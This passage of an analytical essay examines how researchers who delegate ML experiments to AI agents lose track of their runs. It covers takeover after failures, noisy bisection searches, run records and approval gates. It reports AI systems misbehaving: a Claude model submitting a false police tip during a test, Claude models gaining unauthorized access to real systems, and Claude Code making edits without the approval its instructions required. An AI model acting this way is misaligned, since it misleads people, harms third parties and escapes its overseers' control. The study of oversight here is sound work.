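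The planted failure would be the change to the data code from the overnight example. Two hours in, after the runs for three of the learning rates have finished, the instructions call for applying a supplied patch that loads the data faster. The patch also drops the longest documents, but the instructions don't mention this. In the manual group a person applies the patch by hand, and in the agent group the agent applies it. The runs for the last two learning rates then use different data from the first three, and nothing crashes.

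The software would freeze three times for about five minutes: once at a random moment in the second hour, when everything is normal; once while the last two rates are running; and once just before the takeover. The timing of the middle freeze matters most, because the comparison has just gone wrong and the results don't show it yet. Six questions would suit it:

| Level | Question | How to check the answer |
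|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which runs are active, and at which learning rates? | The job scheduler's log |
| 1 | Which version of the data code is each active run using? | The commit stored at launch |
| 2 | Which finished runs can you fairly compare with the active ones? | The data each run read |
| 2 | Run 4 has a lower loss than run 3. What could explain that besides the learning rate? | A list of all differences between the two runs |
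| 3 | Which run will finish next, and when? | The actual finishing times |
| 3 | If nobody steps in, which learning rate will look best at the end? | The final results |

The correct answers must come from the programs that ran the jobs, because an agent's notes could contain the same mistake the researcher made. The other freezes would mix similar questions with harmless ones about file names and disk space, so that the topic of data versions doesn't stand out.

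After five hours, the software would remove access to the agent or the replay and tell participants that the winning learning rate had done badly in a second test. They would then have an hour to find out why and produce a sound comparison. The experimenters would record whether anyone had noticed the problem beforehand and how long participants took to identify the cause and fix it. Participants would need to rerun only the last two rates on the old data or the first three on the new data, so the experimenters could also count unnecessary reruns.

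A short test on the data code, like the ones students took on their games, would show whether knowledge of the code or of the runs better predicts recovery. People who answer more freeze questions correctly might also recover faster than others in their group, but ability could explain part of that link, so the comparison between the manual and replay groups would still matter more.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people per group. For an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, that is 29 people per group, or 116 in all, and nearly 700 hours of researchers' time. An effect of 0.5 would require 63 people per group. Few universities could recruit that many people who train models.

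An AI company could run a simpler version on its own staff by asking researchers two or three questions at random times during the week and checking the answers against the scheduler. This would measure how large the gaps in their knowledge are, but without random assignment or a planted failure, the company could not tell whether agents had caused them.

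## Taking over when something breaks

In a takeover, a person returns to working directly on a task that an agent has been doing. When an experiment breaks, the person has to notice the failure, stop further damage, work out what state the experiment is in, find the cause, fix it, and decide which earlier results are still valid. These steps often overlap, and losing situation awareness can make the person slower and more prone to mistakes at each one.

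No experiment seems to have timed researchers taking over from agents, and the students who extended their games without the agent started with code that mostly worked. The evidence therefore comes from drivers, pilots, software teams and an AI company that found one of its failures late.

### Noticing a failure that sets off no alarm

Late on July 18, 2026, during a test by Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the test had the model make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

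According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The police hadn't noticed it either, because the notification email had gone to spam, and they called the two-month delay "unacceptable." Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups the tip with several other unintended actions and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

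The evidence was in the logs from the first night, but nobody had read it. Nothing had crashed, and the form had gone through. The test instructions told the model not to log in, make purchases or "submit anything destructive," but they did not rule out submitting a form, so an automatic check for broken rules might have missed the problem too. In July, Anthropic had started reviewing old transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests. It began with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk ones like this last. That order is sensible, but it means failures go undiscovered longest where nobody expects them.

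One case can't show how long silent failures usually last, because those people catch within a day rarely make the news. But many faults in experiments are just as hard to notice. After the interrupted change to the data split, for example, a researcher who had lost track of the work might have been pleased with the score of 87.6%.

### Stopping further damage

Anthropic shut down the test process the same day it learned of the tip. Stopping is often the quickest step in research, but people can make things worse if they act before they understand what has happened.

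On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure the Airbus A330's airspeed, making the readings unreliable, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots knew almost at once that something was wrong. According to FlightGlobal, the pilot at the controls pulled the stick back hard, the nose rose to 12 degrees and the aircraft quickly lost speed. A stall warning sounded 46 seconds after the loss of reliable airspeed readings. In a stall, air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to hold the aircraft up. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

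The BEA, France's aviation accident investigation agency, published its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* in 2012. According to a passage quoted in OHS Online's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), a crew should first control the aircraft and then diagnose the problem. The AF 447 crew's initial failure to control the flight path also "made it impossible to understand the situation." As the aircraft climbed and slowed, the pilots had to understand a second emergency as well as the first.

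The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the BEA's director blamed the accident above all on "the crew losing situation awareness." Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies here, because investigators inferred the loss of awareness partly from the crash it is supposed to explain. The copilots also had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. They may have lacked skill as much as awareness, and one accident isn't enough evidence to separate the two.

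Unlike a pilot in the air, a researcher can stabilize most experiments by stopping them. But to stop the right jobs, the researcher has to know what is running. In the overnight example, one agent restarts jobs that crash. If the researcher kills a faulty run and forgets about that agent, it may restart the run ten minutes later. Evaluation jobs may still be loading the run's checkpoints, and another agent may be using the scores from those jobs to choose its next experiment. The researcher can stop everything to be safe, but that also halts the healthy runs. Someone who knew which jobs depended on the faulty run could stop only that run and those jobs.

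A hasty response can also destroy evidence. Many training programs keep only the last few checkpoints, so a restarted run may overwrite the last good one. Reverting all nine overnight changes and relaunching adds a tenth change, and the researcher still doesn't know what went wrong, even though reverting may feel safe.

### Regaining control and regaining awareness

People can regain control of a task well before they regain awareness of it. The best measurements of this come from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over.

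*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time runs from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The 520 average times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer if they were holding a device. They were one second faster on their second take-over in an experiment, which suggests that even a little practice helps.

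Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time to respond. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these drivers first assess the situation, for instance by checking the mirrors, so a slower takeover may be better. The meta-analysis does not cover how well drivers took over, but it cites studies in which drivers with little time responded quickly and dangerously, with severe braking or steering.

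In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had twenty people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself, then take over when it asked them to. After taking the wheel, the drivers needed another 15 to 25 seconds to drive normally. That is between five and ten times the average take-over time in the meta-analysis, although the figures come from different experiments. The researchers had expected driving to suffer because people would have to regain awareness while already in control. But they measured things like speed, steering and gaze, not awareness itself, so some of the delay may come from getting used to the controls again.

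A researcher regains control as soon as they can type a command, perhaps a minute after opening a laptop. Regaining situation awareness might take hours, and anything they launch before then is partly a guess.

People also need time to resume their own work after an interruption. The delay before their first action back on the task is called the resumption lag. *Memory for Goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) proposes that a goal someone sets aside becomes harder to recall as time passes, but is easier to recall if they prepared to return to it or if something in front of them reminds them of it. A researcher who is halfway through checking one agent's work when another agent asks for help might shorten the lag by writing down the next thing to check.

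The theory covers only part of a takeover from an agent, because it is about recovering one's own intentions. A half-finished edit might remind a researcher of what they meant to do next, but they can't remember a decision that an agent made while they were asleep. They have to discover it, and by then the experiment may have moved on.

### Reconstructing the state of an experiment

Researchers can usually stop a run and take their time, but they have more hidden state to rebuild than drivers do. A driver can see the road, the other cars and the speedometer within a few seconds, and rarely needs to know which lane the car was in ten minutes ago. A researcher needs to know an experiment's history, because earlier code and settings determine what the current checkpoints and scores mean. Much of that history is out of sight, spread across the job scheduler, configuration files, defaults, launch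 commands, commits and checkpoints.

The researcher in the overnight example came back to fourteen finished jobs, three restarted ones and nine code changes. Going through these 26 items at five minutes each, an invented but modest figure, would take two hours and ten minutes. The researcher would then still have to work out which of the nine changes each job had used.

The plant operators Bainbridge described built up this kind of knowledge before taking over, while the process was running normally. A researcher who has lost track has to build it up after the failure, when some of the numbers on the screen are wrong and it isn't yet clear which.

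### Finding the cause

People find causes partly by spotting something that doesn't fit what they know about a system. Engineers who keep online services running have begun to worry that they will know less about them as AI handles more routine failures. In an example from Great Circle (2026), engineers would once have noticed a discrepancy because they had been troubleshooting the same service a week earlier, but they miss it if an AI tool did that troubleshooting. Engineers who rely on AI during an incident as well as for routine failures start the incident knowing less and learn less as it unfolds.

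InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports a related concern, raised in a discussion among companies in the field, that engineers may join an incident only after AI has done much of the initial investigation, and so miss the context they would have gained by doing it themselves. These accounts are plausible and fit the older research on automation, but they are the opinions of practitioners and vendors, not measurements.

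An engineer who arrives late also finds it harder to judge the AI's diagnosis. Research cited in the InfoQ discussion suggests that people do substantially better with a correct AI diagnosis than without AI, and substantially worse with a wrong one. In a conference talk summarized on daily.dev, Alex Palcuie, who works on the reliability of Anthropic's services, described a wrong diagnosis by Claude. It was good at searching logs but confused correlation with causation, and it mistook a broken KV cache for a lack of capacity. A KV cache stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to recompute them for text it has already processed. When it breaks, the servers probably do much more work and look overloaded. Adding servers would then relieve the overload without fixing the cache. To doubt the diagnosis, an engineer would have to know that traffic hadn't grown, or that someone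 had recently changed the cache.

The largest set of figures on debugging AI-written code comes from a survey reported in InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). InfoQ says the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out the survey for Undo, a company that focuses on AI-powered root-cause analysis. Undo stands to gain if companies conclude that they need help with debugging.

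*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. In the previous six months, 81% of their organizations had had an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools. The leaders estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and said that 35% of AI-generated code went into production before the team fully understood it. Almost all of them (93%) said that an AI hallucination, meaning a confident falsehood, had led someone to misdiagnose a problem.

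The last figure counts leaders who had seen this happen, not how often it happens. The hours are managers' estimates, and without figures from before AI, they can't show that time spent debugging has grown. The companies all had complex, mission-critical software, which probably needed a lot of debugging even without AI. The survey is better evidence that leaders see a lack of understanding as a problem than of how much time it takes up.

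### Searching 64 commits for a regression

A researcher who has no idea which change caused a problem can still find that change by testing. Suppose agents have made 64 commits since a model last scored well, and somewhere among them the average accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.5%, a drop known as a regression.

The researcher tests the version after commit 32. If it scores well, the faulty commit is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Each test in this search, which programmers call bisection, halves the range, from 64 commits to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. That takes six tests, or 18 hours at three hours per training run.

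The trouble is that two runs of the same code rarely get the same score, because training involves random choices such as the order of the data. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The researcher calls a version good if it scores above the midpoint, 79.75%, and bad otherwise. A test then goes wrong if noise pushes the score more than 0.25 points in the wrong direction. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a single-run test is right is

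Φ(0.25 / 0.3) = Φ(0.83) ≈ 0.80.

All six tests have to be right, and the chance of that is 0.80⁶, or about 26%. So after 18 hours of computing, the researcher would probably blame the wrong commit.

Averaging several runs per test helps, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs:

| Runs per test | Noise in the average | Each test right | All six right | Total runs |
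|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 points | 80% | 26% | 6 |
| 4 | 0.15 points | 95% | 75% | 24 |
| 9 | 0.10 points | 99.4% | 96% | 54 |

The 54 runs would take 162 hours one after another, nearly a week, or 18 hours if nine could run at once.

The calculation assumes that a single commit caused the whole drop, that the drop persisted in every later version, and that no other commit affects the score. It also assumes that every version still runs, and that the noise is normally distributed, independent between runs and equally large for every version. The researcher must know both average scores well enough to place the midpoint, and each test must use the same data and settings apart from what the commits changed. If an agent restarts a test on fewer processors, the settings may no longer match, and this may go unnoticed.

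The researcher needs to know both averages. With only one old run and one new run, noise alone would make the new one at least 0.5 points worse about 12% of the time, even if no commit had done any harm. The researcher could then spend a week searching for a harmful commit that doesn't exist.

An early wrong test result is also hard to notice. Suppose commit 10 introduced the fault, but the test of commit 32 scores 79.9% by chance. The researcher rules out the first 32 commits and searches the rest, all of which contain the fault. Even if the other five tests are right, the search wrongly identifies commit 33. Comparing commits 32 and 33 with nine runs each would probably expose the mistake, but that takes another 18 runs.

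A researcher who is aware of recent changes can complete the search with far fewer runs. If they know that only four of the 64 commits could have affected the score, two tests are enough. At nine runs per test, the search takes 18 runs instead of 54 and succeeds about 99% of the time. But the researcher has to be right about the four. If they left out the change to the data code because its commit message was only about speed, they would search the wrong commits and pick one that didn't cause the problem.

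### Changes that cause harm only together

More runs can't help if no single commit caused the drop. Suppose commit 20 makes the program multiply the learning rate by the number of processors. All runs use one processor at the time, so nothing changes. Commit 45 then spreads each run over four processors without changing the number of images per update. Commit 45 would have been harmless by itself, but combined with commit 20 it quadruples the learning rate.

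| Commit 20 included | Commit 45 included | Learning rate used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.02 | 80.0% |
| Yes | No | 0.02 | 80.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | 80.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.08 | 79.5% |

Without any noise, the researcher would find that commits 32, 40 and 44 are good and that 48, 46 and 45 are bad. Every test result would be correct, and the search would identify commit 45 as the cause. Removing that commit would bring the score back to 80%, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis. But the multiplication from commit 20 would still be in the code, and the next person to use eight processors would get eight times the learning rate they asked for.

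To find the other half of the cause, the researcher could add the change from commit 45 to older versions and run a second search over the 44 commits before it. This takes up to six more tests, or 54 more runs, and works only if the change is compatible with the older code. Testing every pair of commits would mean 2,016 combinations. The researcher also has to suspect that there is another half. The best clue is that commit 45 looks harmless, and only someone who understands the training code would find that suspicious.

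Bisection can also fail if a fault disappears and comes back, like the evaluation mistake that the agent in Kim and Ailamaki's story reintroduced after fixing it. If a fault arrives in commit 20, disappears in commit 40 and returns in commit 50, commit 32 fails its test and the search ends at commit 20. The researcher then tries to fix what commit 40 already fixed, and the score stays low.

### Repairing the fault

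Once the researcher understands how the two commits interact, the repair may take one line. They could remove the multiplication, or keep it and lower the learning rate to match. To choose, they need to know what else now depends on the faulty behavior. Suppose an agent working on a related experiment noticed poor results after commit 45 and cut its learning rate from 0.02 to 0.005. With four processors, the multiplication brought that back to 0.02. If the researcher now removes the multiplication, the other experiment will train at a quarter of the rate it should.

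A researcher who had made these changes by hand would probably remember lowering the rate. One who has lost track may find out only when the second experiment gets worse, and the repair then looks like a new failure. An agent that is still working may also put the line back if it has instructions to use the multiplication.

The researcher also has to check that the repair worked, and noise in the scores makes this difficult, as it did during the search. One run at 80.1% is weak evidence that the problem has gone. A version with the fault would score at least that high about 2% of the time, and a partial repair that recovered only 0.3 points would do so about 16% of the time.

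### Deciding which earlier results still stand

A repair corrects future runs but leaves the old scores in the results table. Suppose the agents completed 40 runs during the week, and 12 of them used both commits. A researcher who can identify those 12 has to repeat at most 36 hours of computing. Otherwise, the researcher must either spend 120 hours repeating all 40 or keep some results without knowing whether they are sound.

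Some of the 12 runs are still useful. A run labeled 0.02 was a valid test of a learning rate of 0.08, so the researcher may only need to correct the label. If two of the 12 compared training with and without data augmentation, that comparison is still fair, though it applies to the higher rate. Comparisons between one of the 12 and one of the other 28 are suspect, because they mix the effect of the fault with the effect under study. Any decision based on such a comparison needs rechecking, including an agent's choice of what to run next.

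It can be hard to find every affected run even with good logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic first searched, with help from an AI agent, about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

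To choose which transcripts to search, Anthropic needed to know which tests had been online, and its uncertainty about that was part of the original problem. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many, so it no longer had to know this in advance. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

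## Records and review points that preserve or restore awareness

The false police tip sat in Anthropic's test logs for 72 days before anyone at the company learned of it. Better records don't guarantee that anyone knows more, because people still have to take in what the records contain. Records are necessary, since a researcher can't look up a setting that no program stored, but they mostly help with perception, the first of Endsley's levels.

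*Epistemological Debt* (2026), a proposal for software teams that rely on AI, distinguishes measures that help people form or update their understanding from safeguards that only limit the damage from poor understanding. Requiring a researcher to explain a change before accepting it builds understanding. A rule that keeps agents away from the evaluation code overnight is a safeguard, because it prevents some damage even if the researcher learns nothing.

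### Records fixed before a run starts

In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models benefit from passing text through some of their layers twice, and found that the repetition itself added almost nothing. The researchers posed the questions, while AI agents wrote code, reviewed changes and ran the experiments. Over 36 days, the team carried out 12 studies and kept 482 run records, including 31 for runs that failed or were killed. That is about 13 records a day, close to the fourteen finished jobs in the overnight example.

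The team's software creates each record before the run enters the queue for a processor, and nobody can change the recorded parameters afterward. A run can wait for hours, and an agent may commit new code in the meantime, so a program that looked up the code version only when the run ended could store the wrong one.

| Recorded item | Meaning | Example of a problem it could expose |
|---|---|---|
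| Commit | The saved version of the code | The last two learning rates ran on new data code |
| Working-tree state | Whether the files on disk contained edits that nobody had committed | An agent launched a run from a half-finished edit |
| Resolved configuration | The final value of every setting, after the program has combined defaults, files and launch options | The baseline ran on four processors with flipping on |
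| Hash of the data | A short code computed from the data, which changes if the data does | Someone replaced the dataset between two runs |
| Hash of the environment | A similar code for the installed software | Someone upgraded a library between two runs |

In the overnight example, the hash of the stored data would be the same for all five learning rates, because the new code drops the longest documents only while loading them. Only the commit would differ. The record would contain the level 1 information about which code each run used, but a researcher would have to notice the difference, read the change and reach the level 2 conclusion that it spoiled the comparison.

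Tian and colleagues automated part of that comparison. For each study, the researchers write or approve a specification that names the models, the only differences allowed between them, the settings they share and the settings that may vary. A program then compares the specification with each run's own record, rather than an agent's report, and lists every undeclared difference. An agent must stop any run that violates a fixed setting and take undeclared differences to the researchers.

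This saves a lot of reading, since 13 records a day at three minutes each would take about 40 minutes. In one study, the agents launched and checked eight runs within three and a quarter hours of the team publishing the specification, and the checker printed "no deviation."

A researcher who reads those two words learns that the runs are comparable, but not what the runs are doing. The checker also can't find a fault that every run shares unless the specification rules it out. For example, if an interrupted change to the data split affected every run and the specification didn't mention the split, the checker would list no differences.

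The team also launches each batch of runs from a single commit. Under that rule, the last two learning rates in the overnight example would have used the old data code, regardless of what an agent committed at 2 a.m. The comparison would have been fair even if the researcher didn't know about the change.

Eleven of the 12 studies registered predictions before the results came in. Making a prediction is the closest thing in the protocol to a level 3 exercise, because someone has to say what should happen next. A surprising result then gives them a reason to look more closely. For example, the team predicted that halving the output of certain layers would lower the test loss by more than 2 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The first run showed a drop of 4.0 thousandths, as predicted. The team kept that figure alongside the average over three runs with different random choices, which was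 a drop of only 1.4 thousandths and within the noise.

A researcher who approves a prediction drafted by an agent probably benefits less from it than one who works out the prediction alone. Tian and colleagues' project shows that a team can keep such records at this scale. It doesn't show whether the records kept anyone aware, because they didn't measure what the researchers knew about their runs.

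### One log and one change at a time

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which one agent had about ten weeks to improve the design of an image classifier. The agent tried roughly a hundred changes, one after another, and recorded them all in a single log.

Each entry had seven fields: a title, the motivation, the published work behind the idea, the exact change, the budget, the result and the status. The agent wrote down its reasons and the planned change before the run, then added the result. If the change beat the best score so far, the agent committed it. Otherwise it restored the old code and left the entry in the log.

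In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, every accepted change had its own commit, with a score and a stated reason. If accuracy later fell, a researcher could often start by reading the list of scores instead of retraining old versions for a bisection search. They ran one experiment at a time because parallel experiments make it harder to tell which change caused a failure. This slowed the project, which spent about 90% of its ten weeks waiting for processors or training. Researchers who keep four or more agents busy at once would lose much of the benefit of those agents if they ran experiments one at a time.

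A tidy log can also preserve a wrong conclusion. The agent accepted one change because accuracy rose by 0.01 percentage points. The team did not repeat every accepted change with different random choices, and a gain that small is nearly meaningless. Even if the noise in a score were only 0.1 points, a change with no effect would appear to gain at least 0.01 points about 47% of the time. The log marks accepted changes as "pushed," and a reader who trusts that status would count this change as an improvement.

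Short summaries of the log can be puzzling too. The published results table lists one change that the agent discarded even though accuracy was 2.77 points higher. The row has no space for a reason, so readers must find the full entry to learn why.

Some findings also stopped holding when the dataset and model changed. On a dataset with ten categories, turning off two methods that mix training images together raised accuracy by 0.68 points. The agent kept that setting without rechecking it when it moved to a dataset with a hundred categories and a larger model, where turning one of the methods back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend labeling every finding with the dataset, model size and training length behind it. Such a label would help comprehension by letting a reader judge whether the finding still applied.

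The log was a poor guide to what the agent would do next. Late in the project, entries repeatedly included lines such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family," but the agent then proposed another small variation on the same design.

### When the log gets too long

Over the longest stretches of work, the log became too long for the agent to attend to effectively. The team had the agent write a short synthesis of what it had learned, update it periodically, and read it along with the full log at the start of each session. Safdar and Saadeldin report that the agent's later proposals became more coherent, though they had no comparison run without the synthesis.

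People run into the same limit. A hundred entries at three minutes each would take five hours to read, so a busy supervisor will be tempted to read only the synthesis. The supervisor then depends again on what the agent chose to include, and an early mistake can spread. Suppose the agent compares augmentation against the baseline with hidden flipping and concludes that augmentation barely helps. It records this in the synthesis as a general finding, then cites it in later entries as a reason not to try augmentation again. By the end, the claim appears in twenty places and looks well supported, although it rests on one faulty comparison.

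If each statement in a synthesis cites the runs behind it, a researcher can check a few statements against the run records. This takes much less time than reading all the records, and it can expose an error that rereading the synthesis would not.

The two researchers spent one to two hours a day on "passive oversight" during active phases, mainly watching for the agent to get stuck. The agent sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones and drew conclusions from results that didn't exist yet, until the team gave it a tool that returned only "queued," "running" or "finished." Human readers would probably benefit from the same simplification, but the case study didn't test what its human supervisors knew.

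### Finding every result that rests on a faulty run

A log arranged by date doesn't show which results depend on which. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores these dependencies in a graph as its agents run experiments to improve a language model. The graph records each experiment's starting checkpoint, an action such as training on a certain dataset, the resulting checkpoint, and the evidence about how well it did. It also links each experiment to any earlier one whose checkpoint it continues from. Agents can add to the graph but can't delete from it, and every experiment is marked "accepted" or "flagged."

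Du and colleagues mainly use the links to trace a score back to the work that produced it. For example, they count an experiment as a rule violation if any action behind its checkpoint broke a rule, even if that action happened several experiments earlier.

The same links also work in the other direction. To find the models that rest on a faulty run, a program would flag the run and every experiment downstream of it. *RSI-Master* doesn't include a case where someone did this after a real failure, but an invented example shows what the search would find and miss:

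| Experiment | How it began | Does the search find it? | Does it need rechecking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From the original model, with faulty data | Yes, as the starting point | Yes |
| B | From A's checkpoint | Yes | Yes |
| C | From B's checkpoint | Yes | Yes |
| D | From the original model, at a learning rate chosen because A scored well | No | Yes |
| E | From the original model, at a learning rate chosen before A ran | No | No |

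Experiment D is the dangerous one because the run itself is valid, but the decision behind it was based on a bad result, and no checkpoint connects the run to that result. An agent creates this kind of dependency when it picks the best of five learning rates and then starts a longer run from scratch.

*RSI-Master* has a second graph, which links each research task to the earlier tasks whose findings the agent received. Every experiment belongs to one task, so a search through both graphs could find D, although it would also flag some experiments only because they came from a related task. If the fault were in a shared dataset or evaluation program, the search would have to start from everything that used it.

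Agents seem to do better work with these records. When Du and colleagues gave coding agents the system's record-keeping and restricted set of actions, the share of experiments with a rule violation fell from 8.2% to 4.7% for Claude Code and from 32.9% to 10.5% for OpenAI's Codex. The full system also has AI reviewers that look at the stored evidence instead of relying only on another agent's summary. Without them, its average score across seven tests fell from 54.5 to 44.7.

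None of this measures human awareness. In the one case of human guidance, an expert studied the results so far and advised the system on what to try next. Within 1.65 hours, the system's score on a 30-problem math test rose from 23.33% to 26.67%, a gain of one problem, while the unguided run stayed at 23.33%.

### Preferences and gates

A researcher can also have agents stop at certain points so that someone reviews the work before it continues. A stopping point that relies only on an instruction to check in is a preference, which the agent may ignore, whereas a gate uses software to prevent the agent from continuing. Weber's rule about pull requests was only a preference on the day her assistant raced ahead of her checks, the episode behind the term "oversight inversion."

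Shukla, Feng and colleagues (*Hedwig*, 2026) compared Claude Code with their own coding agent, also called Hedwig, which uses a separate program to decide when to ask for approval. Claude Code received written instructions from an imaginary cautious developer. An AI judge decided that 4 of the 11 edits required approval under those instructions. Claude Code asked about two of them and made the other two without asking, although both changed a function's inputs, which the instructions explicitly covered. Hedwig asked about all four, and about two others that didn't need approval.

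The test doesn't establish which agent is better, because it was a single run on two small tasks and Hedwig started with 20 simulated decisions by the same developer. It does show that an agent can fail to follow a clearly worded preference. Claude Code also supports enforced gates if someone programs them for the project.

Tian and colleagues used four gates in their project:

- approving new work, or a change to what a study compares
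- merging a code change
- launching a batch of runs that would exceed the budget
- concluding a study

At each gate, the agent presents its evidence, at most three options and a recommendation. It can merge code by itself only if the researchers have delegated that decision, the latest version has passed review, and the change doesn't touch the configurations, data, evaluation or rules. In the overnight example, an agent would have had to stop before declaring a winning learning rate and starting a longer run with it. But the researchers could delegate decisions at the gates, so we can't tell from the number of gates how often a person decided.

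Developers seem to want a moderate number of check-ins. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents by Shukla and colleagues, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that 81% preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps instead of only at the end, and that participants finished 13.54% sooner when they did so. These results concern preference and speed, and people might well prefer an arrangement that leaves them less aware, so the results don't settle where review points should go.

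### Routine approval

An approval gate makes the agent stop, but the person can still approve the request without checking it. Suppose agents make 40 requests a day, four of which contain a serious mistake, and each request takes five minutes to check properly. A researcher with one hour can check 12. If every request has a gate, and the researcher checks 12 at random and approves the rest unchecked, they will examine 1.2 of the four mistakes on average. If the team instead puts gates only on the 12 riskiest requests, and three of the mistakes are among them, the researcher will examine all three. The fourth goes through without approval, but the researcher would probably have approved it unchecked if every request had a gate.

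Hedwig learns from a developer's approvals and becomes less likely to ask about a kind of change after the developer has approved similar ones. A developer who approves changes without reading them may therefore cause it to stop asking. Hedwig also takes into account how carefully people review changes, which might limit this problem. Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested Hedwig with users.

A review gate can require an explanation as well as approval. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) tested an "Explanation Gate," which required novice programmers to explain AI-written code while building a program. A comparison group used the same AI model for the same task without the gate. Both groups' programs worked equally well at first. When the novices later had to repair their code, the group with the gate had a success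 rate 38 percentage points higher than the other group's and about half its failure rate.

This is the best direct evidence that a review point can improve people's understanding, as opposed to their approval decisions. It comes from beginners and concerns code rather than experiment runs. Experienced researchers would soon tire of explaining every small edit, but they could answer one question at an important review point. After a change to the data code, for example, they could say which finished runs are still comparable with new ones. They would have to understand the change to answer, and the run records would show whether they were right.

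### A diagram of the code

Chou and colleagues tried to keep people informed without stopping the agent. Their interface, Vibe-GUIDE, shows a diagram of the project beside the chat. The diagram has at most about eight cards, each representing something the program does, and labeled arrows show how these parts work together. A card blinks while the agent works on the corresponding files, and changed parts stay highlighted until the person's next action. The highlights help people perceive recent changes, and the arrows help them comprehend the program.

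Sixteen developers worked with the same agent on three tasks that built on one another. Half of the developers had the diagram, and the rest had only the chat. They then answered questions about the project. On the features they had just built, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it, so the diagram made little difference overall. Both scores were low, although every task had passed its tests.

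The groups did know different things. Across those questions, the eight diagram users earned 37 points for explaining how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 in the chat group, but only 7 points for exact code locations, compared with 17. That may be a good trade, since a search can find a location much more easily than it can explain a relationship. The diagram users also slowed down less. Their later tasks took a median of 0.4 minutes longer than their first, compared with 4.5 minutes in the chat group. Chou and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and they treat it as something to test again.

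Participants could look at the interface while answering, so the scores measure what they could find out rather than what they had in mind. The activity logs are better evidence of what they paid attention to. After 19 of the requests, the diagram showed which parts had changed, but participants opened or searched for one of those parts before their next request in only nine of those cases. They may have noticed some of the other changes at a glance, but all eight said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them.

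A language model draws the diagram from the code, so the diagram could describe a part wrongly and mislead everyone who relies on it. It also doesn't show runs. A version for experiments could highlight new, restarted and stale runs, but it should get that information from the job scheduler and the run records, not from an agent's notes.

### Keeping some steps in human hands

Researchers can also keep some of the work for themselves, which is an intermediate level of automation. The older experiments provide mixed support for this approach and are a poor guide to which steps in an AI experiment a person should keep.

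Safdar and Saadeldin made only the broad decisions, such as the research question, the size of the model and when to move to a harder dataset. The agent chose every experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results. People who divide the work this way will know what the project is for, but may not know why the last five changes failed.

The specifications in *LoopTitan* are closer to the experiments. A researcher who writes one has to decide what to compare, what to hold constant and what would count as an answer. Making these decisions gives them much of the knowledge they will need to notice that a comparison has gone wrong. The project also allowed researchers to approve a specification drafted by an agent, and a researcher who does this may skip most of that thinking.

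*Epistemological Debt* proposes a stricter rule. Before using generative AI on a defined part of a program, the person responsible for that part would have to work out a change and defend it without AI. The rule would apply to experienced programmers too if the code was new to them. Nobody appears to have tested it, and it would take time that researchers adopted agents to save.

For a small part of a research project, it might still make sense for a researcher to trace by hand how the code takes an image from the raw data to a test score, before any agent edits that code. They would then know that the training and evaluation programs read the data split from different files, and would have good reason to check both after interrupting an agent. If agents later rewrote the data code, the researcher would have to trace it again.

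## Whether researchers need this awareness if agents can make the repairs

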